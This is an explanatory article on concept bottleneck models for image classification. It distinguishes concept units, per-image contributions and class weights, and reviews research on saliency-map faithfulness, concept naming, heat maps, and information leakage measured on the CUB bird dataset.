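# Levels of explanation in concept-based neural classifiers: concepts, contributions and class weights

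## Concept-based classifiers and their three levels of explanation

A concept-based classifier is a neural network that classifies an input using properties a person can name. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates how strongly the photograph shows each item on a fixed list ("red head", "striped back", "yellow bill"), then uses those estimates to predict the species. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Its main attraction is that people can read the intermediate estimates, which they can rarely do with an ordinary network.

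An ordinary neural classifier takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of every pixel of a photograph in three colours, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one number per class, called the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the predictions mostly agree with the labels. The finished network may have tens of millions of weights, none of which has a predefined meaning.

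### Explanations in pixels

Image classifiers have usually been explained with saliency maps, images in which brightness marks how much each pixel of the input mattered. The simplest version shows the derivative $\partial S_k/\partial x$, where $S_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $x$. It measures how much the logit changes for a small change in each pixel. Many refinements followed, and people tended to judge them by whether the highlighted region looked sensible.

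That turned out to be a poor test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and redrew the maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while computing the derivative, did not change, even when nothing the network had learned remained. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that involves no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of the bird survived several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost at once. Maps from the plain derivative and from Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, did change,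 as they should.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and convincing if it looks right to the person reading it. In the experiment, the Guided Backpropagation maps were convincing but could not have been faithful, because they stayed the same when the model changed.

People also misread the maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was correct. They tested each network on pictures without captions to see whether it relied on the object or the text. They then showed saliency maps to 50 crowd workers and asked how important the object and the caption had been to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and workers were very confident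 about as often when wrong as when right. This was a small study of two saliency methods. Saliency maps did better in a later experiment with the same design, in *Visual-TCAV* (2024). Grad-CAM conveyed the more important concept in 71.67% of cases and Integrated Gradients in 65.83%, compared with 98.33% for maps tied to named concepts. The published prompts suggest that the judges were AI models, so the figures may not carry over to people. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found null effects more often than benefits, and found that saliency maps led people to agree with wrong predictions.

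Even a faithful saliency map shows only where the network is responding, not what it is responding to. A bright patch over a bird's head could mean that the network responds to the colour of the head, to a crest, or to a ring around the eye, and the reader has to work out which. Kim and colleagues describe this as a mismatch of vocabularies, because the network's quantities are pixels and activations while people think in concepts, and an interpretation has to translate from the first to the second. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) also points out that "why this class?" and "why this class and not that one?" call for different maps, as do questions about a narrow class and about a broad group, and that users who don't know which question a map answers may misinterpret it.

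### The concept bottleneck model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a layer of named concepts into the network. Researchers had used named attributes to recognise faces and animals as early as 2009, but networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could include a concept layer with little loss of accuracy.

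Their model has the form $f(g(x))$. The function $g$ turns the input into concept scores, one number per concept, and $f$ turns the concept scores into a prediction. Most of $g$ is the backbone, a large network that converts pixels into features without names. A small layer on top of the backbone converts the features into scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$. The function $f$ is the final layer. When it is linear, the logit of class $k$ is

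$$\text{logit}_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{kj}\, s_j ,$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the concept-to-class weight of concept $j$ for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. Nothing else reaches the final layer. Two photographs with the same concept scores must therefore get the same prediction, however different they look.

This only works well if the concepts contain all the information needed for the task. If two species of sparrow have the same listed attributes, perfect concept scores cannot separate them. Either the classifier is less accurate, or the scores also encode information about the class that the concept names don't describe, which researchers call leakage.

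Most of the experiments use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowd workers who were not birders labelled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Their labels were noisy, since workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote on each attribute within each species, applied the result to every bird of that species, and kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. This makes the labels cleaner, but they no longer always match the photograph. A bird keeps its belly-colour label even if a branch hides the belly, and males and females share labels even where their plumage differs. Because each species has a single list of attributes, the training set contains at most 200 different lists.

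The two parts of the model can learn in different orders. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the human concept labels from photographs, and $f$ separately learns to predict the species from the human labels; the two meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ actually produces, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

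$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong species, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero the concept labels drop out and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer in it. A very large $\lambda$ amounts to sequential training.

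On CUB, with a linear final layer, Koh and colleagues found these error rates:

| Training | The final layer learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | human concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | scores from a finished concept layer | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint ($\lambda = 0.01$) | scores from a concept layer still in training | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% (read out afterwards) |

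The bottleneck reduces performance on birds, and joint training recovers most of the loss. On the paper's other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck did not reduce performance. The concept error rates overstate how well the models detect attributes, because most attributes are absent from most species and a model can be right much of the time by predicting that they are absent. The F1 score, which measures only how well a model finds the attributes that are present, is a fairer guide. It is 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for concepts read out of the ordinary network.

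Joint training has a low species error, but it makes leakage more likely because it adjusts the concept scores themselves to get the species right. The table doesn't show this leakage. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes independent training as the usual choice for avoiding leakage, though it can require human concept labels for both halves of the model, and such labels are often missing.

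### Concept layers added afterwards

All three regimes assume that the model is trained with concepts from the start, but often the network already exists. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) leave a trained backbone unchanged, fit a concept layer on top of its features without any human concept labels, and then train a new, sparse final layer on the concept scores. Their CUB model identifies 74.3% of test birds, against 76.7% for the standard network. Their model for ImageNet, a general collection of more than a million images, uses 4,505 concepts and reaches 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the standard network. An earlier variant, the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, also trains only the end of the network, with an optional bypass that corrects the prediction directly from the backbone's features. The bypass raises accuracy, but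 its share of the prediction can't be explained by concepts.

Both approaches differ from studying an unmodified network from outside. An analyst can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off the network's internal activations, without changing the network. But as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a successful probe may have found only a correlation, and the network may not use what the probe detects. Adding a concept layer and a new final layer removes that doubt, since the new predictions do depend on the concept scores. But this creates a new model, and explanations of its predictions don't show how the original network reached its decisions.

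The literature on CBMs has grown quickly. Of the more than 100 papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, two are from 2020 and 50 are from 2025. Over 80% deal only with images, and linear final layers are by far the most common. Their survey is the best overview of how these models differ in construction. It distinguishes deciding which concepts a model should have and what they mean from tying each concept to patterns in the input, a distinction that earlier work had mostly left implicit.

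### Three questions

Suppose a CBM labels a photograph "species A". A person might have several questions about this label, and the answers come from different parts of the model.

One level of explanation is what a given unit responds to. A concept unit is the part of the network that outputs one concept's score, and its name, such as "red head", is a claim about what raises that score. The claim is global, meaning that it should hold for all inputs, but evidence for it can be local, or tied to a single input. For example, a heat map can mark the region that raised the score in one photograph.

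Another level explains why the model made a particular prediction. It lists the concept contributions, which are the amounts each concept added to the logit for that photograph. With a linear final layer, Oikarinen and colleagues compute each contribution as the weight times the standardised score, $w_{kj}s_j$, where each concept's scores are rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data. For one woodpecker, the largest contribution in their CUB model came from "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also added to the logit. This explanation is local, so another photograph of the same species may get a different one.

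The third question is what rule holds for the class. The answer is the row of weights $w_{k1}, \dots, w_{km}$, which is global because it is the same for every input. If the final layer is not linear, as in Koh and colleagues' x-ray model, no single number describes a concept's effect on the class for every input, so the rule has to take some other form.

*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) groups explanations a little differently. It surveys the broader field, including methods for networks without a concept layer, in papers up to July 2023, and sorts it into nine categories. It distinguishes node-concept associations (this unit stands for that concept), visualisations of a concept in the input, and class-concept relationships. The first two both concern what a unit responds to. The third covers both contributions and weights, with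 local or global scope as a separate label. For a CBM, it is useful to separate contributions from weights, because they can highlight different concepts in the same model.

### One photograph, two species

An example model small enough to check by hand has three concepts and two species, and its constants $b_k$ are zero. For one photograph, the standardised scores are 2.0 for "red head", −0.5 for "striped back" and 0.1 for "yellow bill". The "red head" score is two standard deviations above the training average, and the "yellow bill" score is close to average.

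| Concept | Score | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| striped back | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| yellow bill | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | | | 2.0 | | 1.3 |

The model predicts A. Somebody who asks what matters for species A in general will look down the column of weights and answer "yellow bill", which has the largest, 1.0. Somebody who asks why this bird came out as A will look at the contributions and answer "red head", which supplied 1.6 of the 2.0, while "yellow bill" supplied 0.1. Both are right. A yellow bill would count heavily for A, but this bird's bill is about as yellow as the average one, so the large weight had almost nothing to multiply. The middle row is less intuitive: the back is less striped than average, the weight is negative, and the product is a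 small point in A's favour. ("Red head" gives B nearly as much as it gives A, so it is a weaker answer to why the model chose A over B.)

Both answers are also faithful in the strict sense that they match the arithmetic of the final layer, where the contributions add up exactly to the logit. But that arithmetic takes the scores as given. Suppose the unit named "red head" responds to reddish bark, because the red-headed birds in the training photographs happened to be sitting on it. The unit could still produce a score of 2.0 on this photograph. The weight would still be 0.8 and the contribution 1.6, and "red head" would still be at the top of a bar chart of contributions. To find out which of the two the unit responds to, somebody has to test it on red-headed birds away from the bark and on bark without the birds.

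## How a single concept gets its meaning and is shown to a user

Whether a "red head" unit responds to heads or to bark depends on how its designers made it. The unit itself is usually simple. It takes the backbone's features $a(x)$ for photograph $x$ and computes a weighted sum,

$$s_j(x) = v_j \cdot a(x),$$

sometimes adding a constant or setting negative results to zero. The vector $v_j$ holds one number per feature. It is a direction in the space of features, and photographs whose features lie far along it get high scores. What a concept means to the model therefore comes down to how somebody chose $v_j$, and there are four main ways to do that.

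### Human labels

The most direct way is to train the unit on labels, as Koh and colleagues do. For the birds, their penalty for a wrong concept score depends on the label $c$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability, and the penalty is

$$-\,c \log \sigma(s) - (1-c)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big).$$

A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the label is "present" and 2.13 if it is "absent". Training lowers the total loss by adjusting the vector and, in these models, the backbone too. For the knee x-rays, where radiologists graded each concept on a scale, the loss is the squared error.

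The unit reproduces any quirks in the labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes how the models split CUB's wing colour, which is a choice among colours, into separate yes-or-no concepts such as "red wings" and "brown wings". Each concept has its own unit and penalty, so the scores for red and brown wings can both be high for the same bird. The species-wide labels are a bigger problem. In training, "red head" means "belongs to one of the species with red heads", so a unit can predict the label well by recognising those species from their wings. This shortcut works less well with the x-ray labels, because two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concept labels.

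### Directions from examples

Kim and colleagues' method needs far fewer labels. To define "striped", an analyst gathers photographs of striped objects (about 30 can be enough) and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through a trained network and records the features at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by these features. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary in feature space, pointing to the striped side.

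If the layer has only two features and the boundary is the line $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 = 5$, the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A photograph with features $(5, 5)$ scores 7 and falls on the striped side, while one with features $(3, 1)$ scores 2.6 and doesn't. Kim and colleagues used such vectors to measure how sensitive an existing network's classes are to a concept. The post-hoc CBM uses them as its concept layer.

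This procedure always returns a vector, even when the examples of the concept are random photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep only concepts whose measured effect on a class differs consistently from chance. Lee and colleagues describe a variant that averages the features of the positive examples, which reduces the influence of the random photographs.

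A stable vector can still represent something other than its label, because it captures whatever distinguishes the examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs.

### Similarities from CLIP

The model CLIP places images and texts in the same vector space, so the similarity between a photograph and a phrase is a single number. Oikarinen and colleagues use these similarities instead of labels in their label-free CBM. To get the list of concepts, they ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class. They then delete phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates of class names or of other concepts, and phrases with low CLIP similarity to the training photographs. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in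 ten classes, the deletions reduce 177 candidates to 147.

The next step fits one unit to each remaining concept. Let $P_{:,j}$ be the column of CLIP similarities between concept $j$ and all the training photographs, and let $q_j$ be the list of the unit's own scores on the same photographs. Training adjusts $v_j$ to maximise

$$\text{sim}(t_j, q_j) = \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar P_{:,j}^{\,3} \rVert},$$

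where $t_j$ is the concept's text, the bar marks standardised values, and the cube applies to each entry separately. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Cubing gives images with extreme scores the most influence. A photograph on which both the unit and CLIP score one standard deviation above average adds 1 to the numerator. If both score three standard deviations above, it adds $27 \times 27 = 729$. Oikarinen and colleagues compared similarity functions on the output units of an ImageNet network, whose correct names are known. Averaged over four sets of test images, the cubed version picked the right name 63% of the time and the plain cosine 10%. The drawback is that middling scores hardly affect the fit, even though the final layer multiplies those scores too.

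After training, Oikarinen and colleagues compute the similarity again on validation photographs and delete every concept below 0.45, a cut-off they chose by hand. On CIFAR-10 this removes "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel", leaving 142 concepts. A unit that passes matches CLIP's scores, but may not match a person's judgement. If CLIP scores "a red head" highly for any picture of a woodpecker, whether or not the head is visible, the unit will learn to do the same and pass. For specialised fields such as medicine, where CLIP may be weak, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human labels if they exist.

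### Units first, names afterwards

Starting from a list of names has a drawback: the backbone may have no features that match some of them. A sparse autoencoder reverses the order. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the backbone's features $a$ from a few active hidden units,

$$\hat a = \sum_c z_c\, p_c ,$$

where $z_c \ge 0$ is the activation of unit $c$ and $p_c$ is its dictionary vector, the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction. A unit with activation 2 and dictionary vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ adds $(1.2, 1.6)$. Training minimises

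$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c z_c .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards leaving units at zero. There are usually many more units than features, but only a few units are active for any one photograph. Researchers hope each unit will come to represent something a person can recognise, but the formula doesn't require this.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, train such an autoencoder on CLIP's image features, without labels. Because CLIP puts text in the same space, they can name a unit by looking up the nearest word,

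$$\text{name}(c) = \arg\max_{w \in \mathcal V} \cos\big(p_c, E_T(w)\big),$$

where $E_T$ is CLIP's text encoder and $\mathcal V$ contains the 20,000 most frequent English words. The named units then serve as the concept layer for several different classification tasks.

The word list limits how good the names can be. Two units were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the list, each unit got the right one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the units were named "prague" and "lisbon". Other units had no good name. In a user study, the worse a unit's dictionary vector matched its word, the less people could find in common among the images that activated it.

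Looking up names in this way requires CLIP as the backbone. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) remove that restriction in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* with a design called M-CBM. They train a sparse autoencoder on the features of any image classifier and discard units that rarely activate. They then use GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, to describe each remaining unit from ten photographs that strongly activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. They choose five of the non-activating photographs for their similarity to the activating ones, so that the description has to be specific.

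De Santis and colleagues treat the resulting name as a hypothesis, and they don't use the autoencoder's units in the final model. For each concept, GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 photographs as showing it or not, and a new concept layer learns from these labels, with the same kind of penalty as in Koh and colleagues' bird model. M-CBM therefore still trains on labels, but a language model supplies them for about 14 cents per concept, or roughly $370 for the 2,648 concepts of the ImageNet model. A bad name still harms the model, because GPT-4.1 labels the photographs according to that name. In a model for skin lesions, some concepts got names about skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the highlighting around a mole.

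### What a name leaves out

A user of the finished model never sees $v_j$. The usual displays are a name, a few images and perhaps a heat map, and each can be misleading. Take an invented "red head" unit that responds about equally to red heads and to reddish bark:

| Photograph | Standardised score |
|---|---|
| Red-headed woodpecker on a reddish trunk | 4.2 |
| Another red-headed woodpecker on a reddish trunk | 3.9 |
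| Red-headed woodpecker in flight | 1.1 |
| Brown bird on a reddish trunk | 1.0 |
| Brown bird on grass | −0.4 |

The name mentions the head but omits the bark. The reason for this mismatch depends on the method. In a labelled or label-free model, the designers choose the name before training, and the unit may then come to represent something different. With an autoencoder, the name is a guess made after training.

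Researchers can also name units in ordinary networks. Network dissection, which Lee and colleagues describe, uses images in which people have outlined each concept. It compares the region where a unit is strongly active with the outlines of a concept, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The concept with enough overlap becomes the unit's name. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) produces a phrase instead. It takes the 15 images that activate the unit most, masks everything except the regions where the activation is above the unit's 99th percentile, and has a captioning model describe what is left. The method favours descriptions that are likely for these regions but unlikely for units in general, so that it doesn't always choose vague phrases.

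### The images that activate a unit most

Software can show a concept to a user by scoring every image in a collection for that concept and displaying the top five or ten. This requires no vocabulary, so it also works for concepts without names. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) present their learned concepts this way in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. They tested the display on 72 people, who had to choose the image that best represented a concept, find the image that didn't belong in a set and name the set.

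For the invented unit, the top two images both show a red-headed woodpecker on a reddish trunk. Someone who has just read "red head" will look at the heads and accept that description. The evidence about bark is in the lower-ranked images, where a red head without the bark scores 1.1 and the bark without a red head scores 1.0.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced an automatic naming method based on CLIP, shows this happening in real networks. For some of the most interpretable units, the names fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% began to show different things that were only loosely related to the name. Colour names continued to fit better than names for more complex concepts. Part of the reason may be that a collection doesn't contain many images of each complex concept, so there are few good matches for the unit.

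O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network on images with a known association between shape and position. The network classified white shapes on a black background, and in about 60% of the training images, squares appeared on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images that most activated the "square" output were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. Among six images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left, which suggests that position alone had raised their scores. The demonstration is small, uses artificial images and concerns a class output rather than a concept unit, but ranking images by activation and showing only the top few works the same way for both.

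Many user studies of concept units show people the images that activate each unit most. Oikarinen and colleagues had people rate every unit of their ImageNet model, and in 76.4% of the ratings, raters agreed that the name matched the images. Each rater saw a unit's top ten validation images, or 0.02% of the 50,000 available. A label-free unit's name should match these images best, since the cubed objective fits the unit mainly to the extremes. Adding a few images from the middle of the activation range would improve the display and take little extra effort.

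### Heat maps

Heat maps are possible because many backbones compute features $a_p$ at each position $p$ of a coarse grid and then average them over the $K$ positions. For a linear unit, the order of averaging and weighting makes no difference:

$$s_j = v_j \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_p a_p = \frac{1}{K} \sum_p v_j \cdot a_p .$$

The numbers $v_j \cdot a_p$ form a concept map whose average equals the score, before any rescaling. On a two-by-two grid, the invented unit might have 5 at the woodpecker's head, 4 at the trunk, 0 in one background cell and −1 in the other, which gives an average of 2. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it, so the user can see that the trunk matters nearly as much as the head.

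Some maps leave out negative values. M-CBM uses such a map, following *Visual-TCAV*, to highlight regions for GPT-4.1. On this kind of map, the example would show 5, 4, 0 and 0, which average 2.25, and the user couldn't tell that one part of the background had lowered the score.

However the map is coloured, a bright cell over the head doesn't prove that the head's own pixels are responsible, because the backbone combines information from a wide area around position $p$ to produce $a_p$. One way to check is to remove something from the photograph and score it again. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, whose model finds its concepts without any names. When they erased the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the score of the concept they took to represent the blade fell sharply.

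### Scores tied to a region

In the label-free CBM, training compares only one score per photograph with CLIP, so the concept map isn't trained to be bright in the right place. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) train the map itself. They make 49 copies of a photograph, draw a red circle on each at a different position in a seven-by-seven grid, and compute CLIP's similarity between each copy and each concept. The circle makes CLIP give more weight to that spot while the rest of the picture remains visible as context. The concept layer then learns to reproduce these similarities at every position, using the cubed objective. Pooling each map gives the concept score that goes to the final layer.

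The heat map is therefore part of the calculation that produces the prediction. The extra training doesn't reduce accuracy. With a sparse final layer, the model reaches 75.3% on ImageNet, about three points more than the label-free CBM.

The maps find whole objects more easily than parts such as heads and wings. In a test on 4,276 images with outlined objects, they classified 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, against 73.0% for the next best method. For that test, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a model whose concepts were the class names, so the result applies to whole objects. On Part-ImageNet, where annotators outlined the parts of objects, this design scored only 16.4 on a measure of how well the maps line up with the outlines.

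The same researchers reached 49.1 on that measure with a newer design. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, use a backbone that produces one feature vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. They train a separate sparse autoencoder on each kind, with 2,048 image-level units and 8,192 patch-level units. A sparse table of non-negative numbers $C_{ij}$, which they call a bridge, then learns to approximate each image-level unit $i$ from the patch-level units:

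$$\hat z_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_j C_{ij}\, \bar z_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the activation of patch-level unit $j$ pooled over the image and $b_i$ is a constant.

To explain an image-level unit, the software lists the patch-level units with the largest contributions $C_{ij}\bar z_j$ and draws a heat map for each. Suppose a "woodpecker" unit has bridge values of 0.5 for "red head" and 0.4 for "bark", and their pooled activations are 2 and 3 respectively. The red head then contributes 1.0 and the bark 1.2. A single heat map would show two bright areas and leave the user to work out what they contained.

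Units that respond to individual image patches also need to be named at the patch level. A method that compares a unit with whole images can label a licence-plate unit "car", because plates nearly always appear on cars. Benou and Riklin Raviv avoid this by comparing the unit's activation with CLIP similarities patch by patch.

The newer design's final layer uses the image-level activations $z_i$, which are computed directly from the whole-image vector. The bridge only approximates these activations, so where its estimate $\hat z_i$ is far from $z_i$, the list of parts explains a number that the classifier doesn't use. The 2025 model doesn't have this drawback because its concept score is the pooled map.

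### Units that no class uses

Names, top images and heat maps all describe what tends to raise a unit's score. They don't involve the final layer, so they can't show whether the score affects any prediction. A unit can have an accurate name and a precise heat map even if its weight is zero for every class.

Such units exist in practice. Schrodi and colleagues counted how many concepts a label-free CBM for ImageNet used to classify a photograph. On average, it used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts. Scores are almost never exactly zero, so the other 283 or so must have had zero weights for all 1,000 classes, even though they had all passed the 0.45 cut-off.

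## Whether a concept score follows the evidence its name suggests

A unit that affects predictions can still mislead, because its score may not depend on what its name describes. This can happen through leakage, where the score carries extra information about the class, or through poor grounding, where the score depends on evidence that a person wouldn't use to recognise the concept. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone, and they need different tests.

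### Two separate failures

Suppose that species A and B are equally common and both have red heads. The label "red head" is 1 for every bird, so it can't distinguish the species. A unit that responds only to the head might still give 0.9 for A, whose red is slightly deeper, and 0.7 for B. A user would read both scores as "the head is red", but the final layer could separate the species with a threshold of 0.8. The score is well grounded because it depends only on the head, but it leaks information about the species that the label doesn't contain.

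Suppose a unit uses wings as a shortcut for recognising red-headed species, and outputs exactly 1 for those species and 0 for all others. The score carries no more information about the species than the label does, so it doesn't leak. But it is still poorly grounded, since covering the bird's head wouldn't change it.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the usual definitions of leakage in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C_i$ be the true label of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the class. Task leakage means that

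$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

In the example, the label contains 0 bits of information about the species and the score contains 1 bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Inter-concept leakage has the same form, with another concept $C_j$ in place of $Y$.

Researchers noticed both problems soon after the first CBMs. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that continuous scores let the final layer use information about the class or about other concepts. Havasi and colleagues (2022) also found that continuous scores carried task information that yes-or-no scores lacked. Rounding the scores to yes or no became a common remedy. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues found that saliency maps for concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour covered the whole bird, a sign of poor grounding.

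*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that leakage falls as the concept labels get more weight in joint training. Leakage remains higher when the final layer receives unbounded scores instead of probabilities, because unbounded scores can carry more extra information.

### How much the bird labels can explain

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for both failures in models trained on the standard bird photographs, starting with the labels. In the original dataset, one crowd worker labelled each photograph and rated their own certainty. Most CBMs train instead on Koh and colleagues' species-wide labels. The two sets agree on only about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain about raises agreement to about 84%, so workers' uncertainty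 explains little of the disagreement. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked the concept as present but the species-wide label marks it as absent.

A detector that reported what each photograph shows would therefore match the species-wide labels about 82% of the time, but Koh and colleagues' models match them about 97% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such models must partly recognise the species and then output its typical attributes, whether or not they are visible. A model that did only this would reach 100% concept accuracy if it recognised every species correctly. The 82% figure is uncertain because workers also made mistakes (one marked body and tail attributes on a photograph that shows only a head), so an ideal detector might match the labels somewhat more often.

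Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the species from the per-photograph labels alone. The best one, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the test birds, whereas CBMs often exceed 70%. Concept scores can legitimately allow higher accuracy than these labels do, because the labels are noisy and a score can express more than a yes or no, such as how dark a wing is. But if the scores contain only information about their concepts, accuracy should still be near 37%, and a much higher accuracy needs an explanation.

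### Paths around the scores

One possible explanation is a bypass. Saralajew and colleagues looked for one in a jointly trained CBM and in a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept with a vector and passes the vectors to its final layer, while the user sees only one score per concept. They trained linear probes to predict the species from different parts of each model. With $A$ for accuracy, they computed three differences:

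$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}} = A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{scores}}, \quad \Delta_{\text{encoding}} = A_{\text{scores}} - A_{\text{rounded}}, \quad \Delta_{\text{embedding}} = A_{\text{vectors}} - A_{\text{scores}}.$$

The bypass gap is the accuracy that the visible scores can't account for. The encoding gap is what disappears when the scores become plain yes-or-no values. The embedding gap is the species information that the hidden vectors hold and the scores don't. In percentages, with gaps computed before rounding, the results were:

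| Model and training labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, species-wide | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| CBM, species-wide | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| CEM, per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| CBM, per photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |

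With per-photograph labels, about 15 percentage points of the CEM's accuracy come from information in its vectors that the user can't see. A probe on the vectors reaches 68.6% accuracy, about the same as the model itself, so a weak probe doesn't explain the lower accuracy from the scores.

The CBM's bypass gap is harder to interpret, because only the scores reach a CBM's final layer and there shouldn't be a path around them. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the final layer was trained together with the backbone, while the probe was trained afterwards, and that this may explain part of the gap.

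The encoding gaps are evidence against rounding as a remedy. With species-wide labels, rounding removes almost no species information, because a row of 112 zeros and ones that matches a species' labels identifies that species.

### How species information gets into the scores

Even without a bypass, a probe can identify 69% of the birds from a CBM's scores. Saralajew and colleagues name four design choices that let species information into the scores, including large receptive fields, shared features and joint training. A receptive field is the area of the photograph that can influence a feature. In common backbones it covers most or all of the image, so a "brown head" unit can respond to the wings or the background. Having every concept unit read the same features encourages features that suit many concepts at once.

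The remaining choice is how the unit computes its score. The weighted sum $v_j \cdot a$ equals

$$\lVert v_j\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert \cos\theta_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the concept's direction and the photograph's features. Only the angle measures how well the features match the concept. If the feature vector doubles in length, every concept score doubles with it. In a standard CBM, Saralajew and colleagues found that the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores and the angle for 0.3%. When they fixed both lengths at 1, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

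To test the other choices, they built models that score each concept by the cosine alone at every position in the image and keep the highest value. A linear probe then predicts the species only from these scores, so its accuracy measures how much species information they contain. Some models used BagNet backbones, in which each feature depends only on a small square patch of the image. They trained all the models on species-wide labels.

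| Backbone and area behind each feature | Concept units | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, most or all of the image | separate features | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | separate features | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | separate features | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
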